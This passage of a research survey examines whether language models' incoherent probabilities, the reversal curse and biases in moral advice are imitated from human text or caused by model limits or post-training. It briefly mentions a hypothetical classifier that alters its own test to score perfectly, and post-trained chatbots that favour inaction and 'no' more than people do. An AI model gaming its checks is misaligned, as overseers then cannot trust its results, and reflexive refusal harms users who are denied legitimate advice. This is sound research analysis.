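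Each view is coherent. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will put A at 30% and B at 40%, as in view 1. But it will put "A or B" at 30%, because views 2 and 3 both give that figure and have a combined confidence of 0.6. Goldstein turns this into a Dutch book with bets that pay $100. The model buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. It must pay out on the third bet whatever it wins on the first two, so it always loses $40. Goldstein also gives a version for preferences, in which a model divided between several rankings ends up with cyclic preferences, just as a predictor of disagreeing writers can.

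Any finite reasoner is incoherent somewhere, for example about whether the 300-digit number is prime. Goldstein's argument, if its premises hold, shows that a model can be incoherent even about three simple claims. More computation would not help, because the conflict comes from stating the most probable figure. A person who answered this way would be just as incoherent. Goldstein points out that a rational person would average the three views, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". A model that always gives its most probable answer is persistently incoherent. A model that samples its answers gives the same coherent figures as the rational person on average, so its incoherence here is only noise, like that of the writers who disagreed about Linda.

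The fourth premise is the weakest. A model could work out the average and then put nearly all its probability on the answer "21%". Goldstein replies that the training text contains varied claims about likelihood and that training penalises extreme predictions, so the model's probabilities should stay spread out. This is a good reason to expect uncertainty in many cases, but not a guarantee. A model asked for 7 × 8 can put almost all its probability on 56, and predicting the next word does not prevent it from doing the same with an average.

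Goldstein also discusses ways around the other premises. A model might keep its answers coherent by giving up semantic coherence, though it would probably predict text less well, and Goldstein leaves open whether this could work for a whole language. The fifth premise matters more in practice. Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents coherence within one conversation, since a model that has already given 30% for A and 40% for B can then give 70% for "A or B". The argument therefore identifies a real risk for models that answer related questions separately, but it doesn't show that a model's answers can never be coherent.

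### Imperfect learning from finite data

Because their training data is limited and their fit is imperfect, models learn many rules only approximately and fill the gaps with what is common in text. As a result, they apply even a simple rule better to some inputs than to others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". In one case, the correct answer ended "writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 produced "writes to our Prophetic Users".

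The same rule decodes every message, so someone who knew the rule would do about equally well on both kinds. Errors like GPT-4's can also make a model contradict itself. Applying this cipher twice returns the original text, so if a model decoded a message into the wrong sentence and then encoded that sentence correctly, it would not get the original message back.

McCoy and colleagues explain the error using Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximising

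P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is in text. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second has no effect. For a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers have a nonzero fit. Suppose the correct sentence has a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.1, but the wrong sentence is 20 times as common. Multiplying the factors gives relative scores of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 2 for the wrong one, so the model favors the wrong one. Human text contains few if any failed decodings of this sort, so the model is not copying a human mistake. The error occurs because the model weights answers by how common they are, which helps it predict text but is inappropriate for this task.

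GPT-4 is now an old model, but the pattern also appeared in a later one. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. On some tasks, the extra tokens closed the gap in accuracy. For example, o1 was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate at forming them from the second letters, which is a much rarer task. However, it used far more tokens on the rarer task.

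### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot do this. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the facts gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the facts gave the name first, it could supply the description from the name 50% of the time and the name from the description 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

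Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they could not check which facts the training text contained or in what order it stated them. Models easily reverse a statement when the fact is in the prompt, so the failure does not come from an inability to reverse statements.

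A model is incoherent if it gives a high probability to "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and a very low one to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", though merely failing to answer a question is not incoherent. A model is unlikely to have learned this inconsistency from people. As Berglund and colleagues note, writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, so a model that had fully learned this pattern would raise the probability of "B is A" after learning "A is B".

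The training objective is a better explanation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes how training on "A is B" directly rewards predicting B after A. The reverse question requires predicting A from B, which training on that sentence never rewards.

The gap is now much smaller, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. Of the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the source's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models.

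Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. The multiple-choice result does not establish this, because a model given the options can check whether the description follows from each name, which uses only the direction it learned. A reasoning model could do the same with names it generates. Either method would give coherent answers even if the model had not stored the reverse fact.

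### Which limits more compute relaxes

Inference compute helps most when the model already has the information it needs but has not combined it. The model can take more steps on a two-part question and compare candidates in several orders. Extra compute can also fix inconsistencies between answers from separate calls. Kotawala let a frontier reasoning model assign questions to other models and revise their answers before submitting them. All 200 of its sets of answers were coherent, using about 6.7 calls per outcome. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same result with one call per outcome. If four probabilities add up to 1.20, a program can subtract 0.05 from each, as long as none falls below zero. But someone has to tell the program which answers must add up to 1, and this is often unclear when an agent works from free text.

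Larger models store more facts, but are not necessarily better at recalling them. Calderon and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of facts, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common as the models grew, peaking at 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. More advanced models had fewer failures of both kinds, but they differ from Gemma in more than size.

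More training on the same kind of text also does little to fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even after trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the original word order within names and other chosen phrases. With the same training compute, these models did far better than standard models on reversal tasks.

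Changing the architecture can work too. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found no reversal curse in BERT, an older model that fills in a gap using the words on both sides of it. But reading in both directions may not be enough. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry compared several such training methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) and found that a model learned to answer with A only if training had required it to predict A. Even then, the models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate facts.

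## Errors that fit both explanations or neither

Finding the same bias in people and in a language model does not show that the model copied it. Both may have the bias for the same underlying reason, or the model may have acquired it in a way unrelated to human text.

### Similar constraints on people and models

Probability judgments are a good place to look for a shared cause, because psychologists have a mathematical account of how people make them. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as rain and cold, and half were about world affairs, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair of events, A and B, the models judged the probability of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B"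 in separate questions.

Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent. Two of these identities are:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

People's answers satisfy the first identity on average but not the second. The deviation is close to zero when there are equal numbers of plus and minus terms, positive when there is one extra plus term, and about twice as large when there are two. All four language models showed the same pattern.

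The models' answers also varied in the same pattern as people's. When Zhu and Griffiths asked a model the same question five times, the answers differed most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of the variance against the average is an inverted U.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed an account of human judgment that produces both patterns. Suppose someone judges the chance of rain by recalling N similar days, x of which were rainy. Simply reporting x/N gives extreme answers when N is small, so that five dry days would make rain impossible. The person therefore combines the sample with a general prior expectation about probabilities, and estimates

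(x + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With β = 1, five dry days give an estimate of 1/7, or 14%. If the underlying probability is θ, the average estimate is

Nθ / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β)

This is closer to 0.5 than θ is, especially when N is small. Suppose N is 8, β is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for "A or B". The average estimates are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.10 too high. This excess is the constant β / (N + 2β), which each plus term adds and each minus term subtracts. According to Zhu and colleagues, people accept this incoherence in return for more accurate estimates.

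Averaging many such answers leaves the gap at 0.10, so the incoherence is persistent. Drawing more samples before each answer would shrink the gap, to 0.01 if N were 98. Averaging a model's answers may therefore fail to remove a contradiction even when too little computation caused it.

Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that language models do something similar. Under certain assumptions, predicting the next token is equivalent to Bayesian inference about the process that generated the text, so a model asked for a probability would combine a prior with the information in the question. One of these assumptions is that the order of the data does not matter, which they accept may not be strictly true of tokens.

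The results fit copying just as well. If the probabilities that people write down lean towards 50%, a good predictor's answers will lean the same way, and its repeated answers will vary as the writers' do. The patterns are also not very distinctive. Any process that turns θ into aθ + c violates the identities this way, because the θ terms cancel and leave one c for each added term in excess of the subtracted ones. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show a similar pattern. The inverted U is also unsurprising, because answers between 0 and 1 can average close to either end only if nearly all of them are close to that end.

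The larger Llama model was less incoherent than the smaller one, and GPT-4 was less incoherent than GPT-3.5, which gives some support to the idea that incoherence comes from a model's own limits. But a larger model may also be better at recognising when to predict a careful writer.

### Learning another mind's limits

A model may show a human limitation because it learned to predict people who have it. Suppose the training text includes transcripts of memory experiments in which people hear 12 digits and repeat as many as they can. A perfect predictor would continue such a transcript with the kinds of mistakes participants make, even though the whole list is in its context and it could repeat every digit. Its mistakes would become more common with longer lists, as people's do. A researcher who saw only this pattern might conclude that the model had limited memory.

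The same problem affects tests of the resource-rational account. If people adjust less from an anchor when they are rushed, a model that predicts human text well will also adjust less when the prompt describes someone who is rushed. Errors that grow with difficulty or time pressure are therefore weak evidence that the model itself lacks computation.

Pretraining seems to produce good predictors of people in experiments. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models assigned to each participant's responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and newer Qwen base models did better than older ones.

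Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model trained further on transcripts from an earlier, smaller collection. Centaur predicted people better even on tasks that were new to it, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. It may have learned something general about how human limits shape choices, or simpler regularities, such as how often people repeat their last response. The overall score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

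### Falling back on the common answer

Under the Bayesian Sampler, a person who draws no samples has only the prior to go on and answers 0.5 to everything. A language model that cannot work out an answer may likewise rely on a default, which could be whatever people usually write. GPT-4 did this when it decoded messages into common phrases. If what people usually write is wrong, the model's limits and its training text both contribute to the error.

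Suppose a model faces a new version of the Linda problem, and people in the model's training text give the incoherent answer to such problems nine times as often as the coherent one. The model's own brief reasoning favours the coherent answer by a factor of 3. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are 9 to 3 for the incoherent answer, so the model gives it 75% of the time. If both answers were equally common in the text, the odds would be 1 to 3 and the model would give the incoherent answer 25% of the time. With the original text, if more computation raised the factor from 3 to 30, the odds would be 9 to 30 and the error rate would be 23%. Changing either the text or the computation would therefore remove most of the error.

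### Biases from post-training

Some biases may come from neither pretraining text nor a model's limits. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In their first study, they gave 285 people and the four models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, they reworded the dilemmas and added everyday ones from Reddit.

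In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people. Most also had a bias towards answering "no", so their advice depended on whether the question was about doing something or not doing it. On the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

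A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to help a roommate and when asked whether not to help has contradicted itself. Omission bias is less clearly incoherent, because according to some moral theories, causing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who holds such a theory can prefer inaction in both versions of a dilemma without having cyclic preferences.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chatbot version and with Centaur, which had extra training after pretraining on human choices instead of chatbot responses. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two did not. Because Centaur did not have them, extra training in itself does not seem to cause the biases. Centaur's result also makes it less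 likely that the base model seemed unbiased only because it had trouble with the questions.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots, which would make them reward-induced. Their comparison involves only one family of models and does not identify which part of that training was responsible. Raters could have passed on their own preference for inaction, or they could have favoured cautious advice, which often means answering "no" when someone asks whether to do something drastic. Swapping the tuning data between models would be a more direct test.

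The yes-no bias is also several biases, since a model may prefer the word "yes", the option listed first, or the act of agreeing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by asking models whether they approved or opposed, reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B. The experiment used 20 moral dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials.

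On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an overall pull of −0.91 towards "no". Of this, −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option listed last. Huang found no clear preference for rejecting the proposal itself. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no overall pull, at −0.08, and would have passed a test that only reversed the question. But with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for agreeing, whichever label meant agreement.

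These biases may have different causes. Left-to-right processing could plausibly explain the effect of position, and training on ratings could explain the preference for agreeing, though Huang tested neither. The effects of reasoning only partly help to distinguish the causes. At the highest setting, reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but left a bias towards one of the words. In Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the overall bias by 0.70, more than the effect of position could account for.

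A bias from post-training can still depend on a model's limits. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured omission bias in eight post-trained models with 218 pairs of questions. In one version of a question about an injured deer, a friend is waiting for permission to put it out of its misery. In the other, the friend will do so unless someone intervenes. A model that says "no" to both giving permission and intervening favours inaction whatever happens to the deer. Llama 3.1 did this in 49% of pairs with 8 billion parameters and in 11% with 70 billion. The rate also fell with size in Gemma 3, from 55% to 30%, and in Qwen3.5, from 27% to 17%.

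Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced the bias, although some then began answering "yes" to both questions. The bias may come from a cautious default that a model learns in post-training and relies on less when it can reason better. Huang's results fit this, because the wording of a question mattered most on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. But the smaller and larger models may also have differed in their post-training.

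### Biases larger than human ones

A model that copied human text exactly would show each bias as often as the text does. If 60% of writers give a biased answer in some context and a model gives it 95% of the time, the model is not copying exactly, but it may have learned the bias from the text and then had it strengthened by something else.

Always choosing the most probable answer strengthens a tendency in this way, and post-training can do the same to a lesser degree. In its standard mathematical form, training on ratings multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If raters' slight preference for the common answer multiplied its odds by 6, those odds would rise from 6:4 (60%) to 36:4 (90%).

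*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reviews evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, but its own results show that post-training does more than exaggerate what people do. The study used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, where people bargain, bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained model was better about four times as often as the base model in games with a single round, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries.

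Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends, which makes the predictions more accurate when people behave that way. In the single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution, which matches people's choices in those games fairly well. Post-training could therefore weaken some inherited biases while strengthening others.

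The size of a bias also depends on how decisively a model answers. Huang describes the probability of choosing one side of a dilemma as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

θ is the model's view of the dilemma, from −1 to 1, and m is the push from the wording, which is positive in one version of the question and negative in the other. A smaller s makes the answers more decisive, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take an undecided model with θ = 0 and m = 0.2. If s is 0.4, the two versions give probabilities of 62% and 38%. If s is 0.1, they give 88% and 12%. The gap is about three times as large, although the push is the same. If people's choices followed the same equation, a model that answered more decisively than they do could show a larger bias even if the wording pushed it no harder.

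Neither kind of strengthening easily explains one of Cheung and colleagues' results. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. These participants had no preference for inaction that a model could have exaggerated. The models' greater altruism accounts for part of the 99.25%, but not for the difference between the two conditions. Biases opposite to people's are even harder to explain as exaggerated copies.

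### How much copying explains

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that copying from biased text explains little about models' biases, because it does not predict which biases will appear or account for those that people lack. They propose that models learn accurately from the information they receive but do not account for where it came from. For example, if a thousand websites repeat a claim from a single source, a model may treat each copy as further support.

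An error of this kind comes from the text, but it need not be imitation, because it can occur even if no writer made it. Scholten and colleagues also distinguish it from a lack of capacity, attributing it to the absence of monitoring and control, the processes by which people check and correct their own thinking. That absence would still be a limit of the model in the broad sense, since architecture and training determine what a model checks. Scholten and colleagues probably overstate how completely models lack such checks, since the coding agents in Sun and colleagues' study could usually find the flaws in their own insecure code.

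The criticism is fair if "copying" means only that human text contains biases. But the loss calculation also predicts where a bias will appear and how large it will be, so exaggerated biases are evidence against exact copying.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), gives inheritance a larger role. The paper cites word embeddings, lists of numbers representing words that programs learned from large collections of text before modern chatbots existed. These embeddings reproduced the implicit associations that psychologists had found in people, such as those involving race and gender. This is good evidence of inheritance, because the programs learned from text without human raters. It is weaker evidence about incoherence, because associating a group with unpleasant words does not by itself break any rule of probability or preference.

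Marin-Llobet and colleagues think that models do more than mirror their training text. They cite studies in which models exaggerated human biases, preferred text written by other models, and developed preferences between invented social groups whose members were equally good candidates. A model cannot have copied a prejudice against an invented group, but it could have learned from people to generalise too quickly from a few early examples.

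### A working criterion

One way to classify these errors is by what would remove them. A bias is imitated to the extent that it would disappear if the human text lacked it, and caused by a limit to the extent that it would disappear if the model no longer had that limit. The classification has to specify which limit, because extra reasoning might remove a bias that a larger model answering immediately would still have.

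By this criterion, the bias of the predictor that forgets digits is imitated, even though it looks like the result of limited memory. The biases of the chatbot version of Llama seem to be neither imitated nor caused by the model's limits, since they appeared only after post-training. However, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that model size may matter too. The incoherent probabilities that Zhu and Griffiths found remain unclassified, because their experiment did not vary the training text and the models they compared differed in more than one limit.

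An error can also fit both explanations. In the new version of the Linda problem, the model gave the incoherent answer 75% of the time. Changing the text would reduce this by 50 percentage points, and adding computation would reduce it by 52. These reductions add up to 102 points, more than the original 75, so the error cannot be split into a share imitated from human text and a share caused by the model's own limits.

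## What more compute should do to each kind of incoherence

The forecast that AI systems will become coherent rests on a short argument:

1. Incoherence comes from limited computation.
2. AI systems will have more computation.
3. Therefore, AI systems will become more coherent.

Few people dispute the second premise, although developers can spend extra computation in several ways, which should have different effects. The first premise is more doubtful. It fits limit-caused incoherence fairly well, though some limits, such as separate calls with no shared memory, are not shortages of computation. It fits imitated incoherence badly, because even if people contradict themselves from thinking too little, a model that imitates them copies their contradictions, and giving the model more computation does not change the text it learned from.

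### Arguments for the forecast

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro came close to stating this argument in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013). The paper begins with the designers of a missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, often against a rocket worth a few hundred dollars, so the designers have to weigh expected damage against cost and have good reason to do so consistently. But perfect consistency takes too much computation. With S possible observations, A possible actions and N steps, calculating the best action directly takes about N × S^N × A^N operations. If all three numbers are 10, that is 10^21 operations, and an eleventh step multiplies the total by 110.

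Real systems must therefore approximate. Omohundro expects their designs to progress from simple reactions through learning and deliberation to full rationality as computation grows. Self-Aware Systems' slides *Minds making minds* (2011) add the conjecture that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind their computation allows. Both arguments concern systems that use their computation to act rationally. In pretraining, a language model's computation is used to predict text, so the model need not progress the same way.

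Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from a reference website on AI alignment, bases its argument on optimisation rather than computation. Like Gustafsson's professor, someone with cyclic preferences between three cities could pay for three taxi rides and end up back where they started. Arbital argues that such obvious waste is unlikely to survive strong optimisation, because the programmers, the training process or the agent itself would remove it. It concludes that people should not be able to predict any large, wasteful contradiction in a highly optimised agent.

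According to Arbital, smaller contradictions will remain. Suppose that A is a theorem and B is a lemma that helps to prove it. An agent might give A a low probability and then give "A and B" a higher one, because the mention of B suggests a proof. This breaks the same rule that people break in the Linda problem. More computation would help, since the agent could find the lemma by itself, but there would always be harder theorems on which it made the same mistake.

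Arbital allows two exceptions that are important for language models. The first is a training process that can produce an advanced agent but is sure to overlook some particular incoherence. Pretraining seems to be such a process, because it does not penalise a model for matching a contradiction in its training text. The second is a system that becomes powerful by running known algorithms with a lot of compute but is prevented from improving itself. Scaling up a model is close to this, so Arbital's argument gives little support to a forecast based on compute alone.

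Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends the weaker claim that incoherent agents and their makers have reason to reform the agents, and that incoherent agents may lose out to coherent competitors. But Grace does not know how strong these forces are, and notes that people remain incoherent about the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by ten, so no consistent way of valuing the prizes fits both preferences. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not removed this inconsistency, though Grace says engineers sometimes achieve quickly what evolution did slowly or not at all.

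### Arguments against it

Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, suspects that more computation makes machine learning systems more intelligent but not necessarily more rational. An image classifier could reach perfect accuracy by changing its test so that every image belonged to one category. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning algorithms do not pursue such strategies even when they can. The example is more about pursuing goals than about consistency, since a classifier that leaves its test alone is not contradicting itself. But it illustrates that training can make a system much better at one task without making it rational in general.

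Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of if-then rules. The rules might work well, but nothing would push the robot towards coherence unless some of them led it to reconsider its own design. Grace guessed at the time that machine learning produced systems more like this robot than like agents pursuing a single goal. A base model resembles the robot in at least one way, because predicting the next token does not require it to compare its answers across conversations.

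Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. In a test of the theory, volunteers with research backgrounds listed 60 organisms, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

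This is weak evidence against the forecast. The six people disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that observers may mistake plans they do not understand for incoherence, and that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. Even an accurate ranking would not show why the smarter entities were less coherent, so we could not use it to predict what changing the cause would do.

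### Dividing a model's incoherence into two parts

A model's departure from coherence equals the human departure plus the difference between the model and people:

model's gap = human gap + (model's gap − human gap)

For the Linda problem, the gap is the probability of "A and B" minus the probability of A. A gap above zero breaks the rule, while a gap of zero or less is allowed. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. They show the average answers in human text, in two weak models, and in a model that predicts the text perfectly:

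| | A | A and B | Gap | Difference from human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Weak model X | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Weak model Y | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

Better prediction makes model X more coherent, but only until its gap reaches 0.10. It makes model Y less coherent, because Y started with no violation and acquires one by learning to predict people.

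A weak model can easily be coherent for a bad reason. Model Y might ignore Linda's description and give lower probabilities to longer statements. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would also pass this test. If either model learned to use the description as people do, it would predict human text better and start making the mistake. Imitation is therefore compatible with incoherence either rising or falling from a small model to a large one.

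The equation does not identify a cause, because it holds for any two numbers. A model with a gap of 0.10 may have copied people, or it may estimate probabilities from a few samples, as people perhaps do. Model X's extra 0.15 could come from too little computation, from post-training, or from copying a group of writers who are more biased than average. Two influences could also cancel each other out.

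In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly divide a model's consistent error into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that the second part will dominate as models become more capable if the objective is badly specified. Predicting incoherent text is a badly specified objective if the developers want coherent answers.

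### Larger pretraining runs

More pretraining should make a model's output more like the text it was trained on. A larger model stores more facts, applies rules more reliably and has more layers in which to combine information, which should reduce much of the incoherence caused by its own limits. Its imitated incoherence should approach the level found in human text for the same context.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how larger models can develop stronger biases when the wrong answer is more probable under the training objective. In its example, a task called hindsight neglect, a model must decide whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. Good bets win and bad bets lose in all the prompt's worked examples. A model can therefore match the examples by checking whether the bettor made money, but this rule fails when a good bet loses. Accuracy was near chance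 for models trained with less compute and fell below chance at around 10^22 operations of training compute.

A larger model may do worse when a prompt contains misleading examples because it is better at finding the pattern in them, whether or not people make the same mistake. *Inverse Scaling* proposes misleading examples and imitation of the training data as separate causes of worse performance in larger models, along with repeating memorised text instead of following instructions and solving an easier task in place of the intended one. A bias that grows with model size is therefore not necessarily imitated.

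### Averaging repeated samples

Averaging several answers removes noise and leaves persistent incoherence, whatever its cause. Hägele and colleagues showed the equivalent for errors. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a set of difficult science problems and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

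Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper mainly measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is variance rather than bias. This differs from incoherence between answers, since a model that always gives the same contradictory probabilities for Linda has an error-incoherence of zero if those probabilities are wrong. Error-incoherence can also be high in a model that is almost always right. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error is tiny but almost entirely variance.

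Averaging can even make a contradiction appear more often. Suppose a model's gap on the Linda problem averages 0.10 but varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the variation follows a bell curve, the gap is above zero, which breaks the rule, in 69% of attempts. Averaging 16 attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, so the averaged answers are more stable but break the rule 98% of the time.

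The method of combining answers also matters, because a majority vote can create a cycle, as it did with the three writers. For some decisions, answers can't be combined at all, because, as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent acting in the world usually cannot return to the starting point and try again.

### More reasoning before an answer

More reasoning can reduce incoherence caused by a model's limits. For example, an agent may find the lemma before it states the probability of the theorem. More reasoning can also reduce imitated incoherence. A model that would otherwise give the common answer to the Linda problem may write down that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and then answer correctly. This works only if the model's reasoning brings up the relevant rule and its answer follows that rule instead of the familiar response.

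Inconsistent choices between a sure $500 and a gamble are harder to fix this way. A model given only the version about gains can argue sensibly for taking the sure money, and a model given only the version about losses can argue just as sensibly for gambling to try to avoid the loss. Neither argument contains a mistake that more thought would expose. The answers agree only if the model applies the same standard both times, for example by working out its final wealth and always avoiding risk.

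Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned longer. A model learns to write such reasoning partly from people, so it may use the reasoning to justify the common answer instead of checking it.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Developers can also reward a model for answers that a program has verified as correct. Training then favors using computation to find the right answer, even where most writers are wrong. Correct answers to factual questions cannot contradict one another, so a model that learned to answer all of them correctly would be coherent about them, even if nobody had trained it for coherence.

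Probabilities are harder to check, but a developer can reward forecasts according to what happens. Suppose that A occurs 30% of the time and "A and B" occurs 20% of the time. The penalty for a forecast q is its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecast. It is zero when the model gives the true frequency, and 0.04 when the model gives 0.40 for "A and B". The best forecasts are 0.30 and 0.20, which are coherent. Without waiting for the outcomes, a developer could also penalise any pair of answers that breaks the rule, but a model could still be coherent and badly wrong.

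Many preferences have no correct answer to reward. Someone who always takes the sure money and someone who always gambles are both coherent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences produces a consistent ranking. A consistency check can detect the cycle but can't determine which preference to reverse.

A poorly chosen repair may not work. Grace's *Counterarguments* describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If the agent notices a conflict about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, it will be indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears. But it will still prefer apples to bananas and pears to apples, so the cycle remains. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs.

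Reinforcement learning could still remove a cycle, but only if the training includes situations in which the cycle lowers the model's reward. An agent trained to manage a travel budget would score badly if it kept taking taxis between the same three cities. Training on separate mathematics problems includes no such trips, and it doesn't reward the model for settling which of several people a runaway car should hit. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to make models more coherent about facts, forecasts and the use of resources than about other preferences.

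### Can post-training or prompting save the forecast?

A defender of the forecast can accept that pretraining preserves human incoherence and reply that few people use base models. Post-training replaces the target of imitating human text, and if developers reward coherent answers, more computation should make models better at giving them. This is a good reply, but it depends on what developers reward. Ratings come from people, and raters who would take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss may favour answers that do the same. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computation improve their beliefs. If they are right, post-training on ratings could preserve some of the incoherence that the defender expects it to remove.

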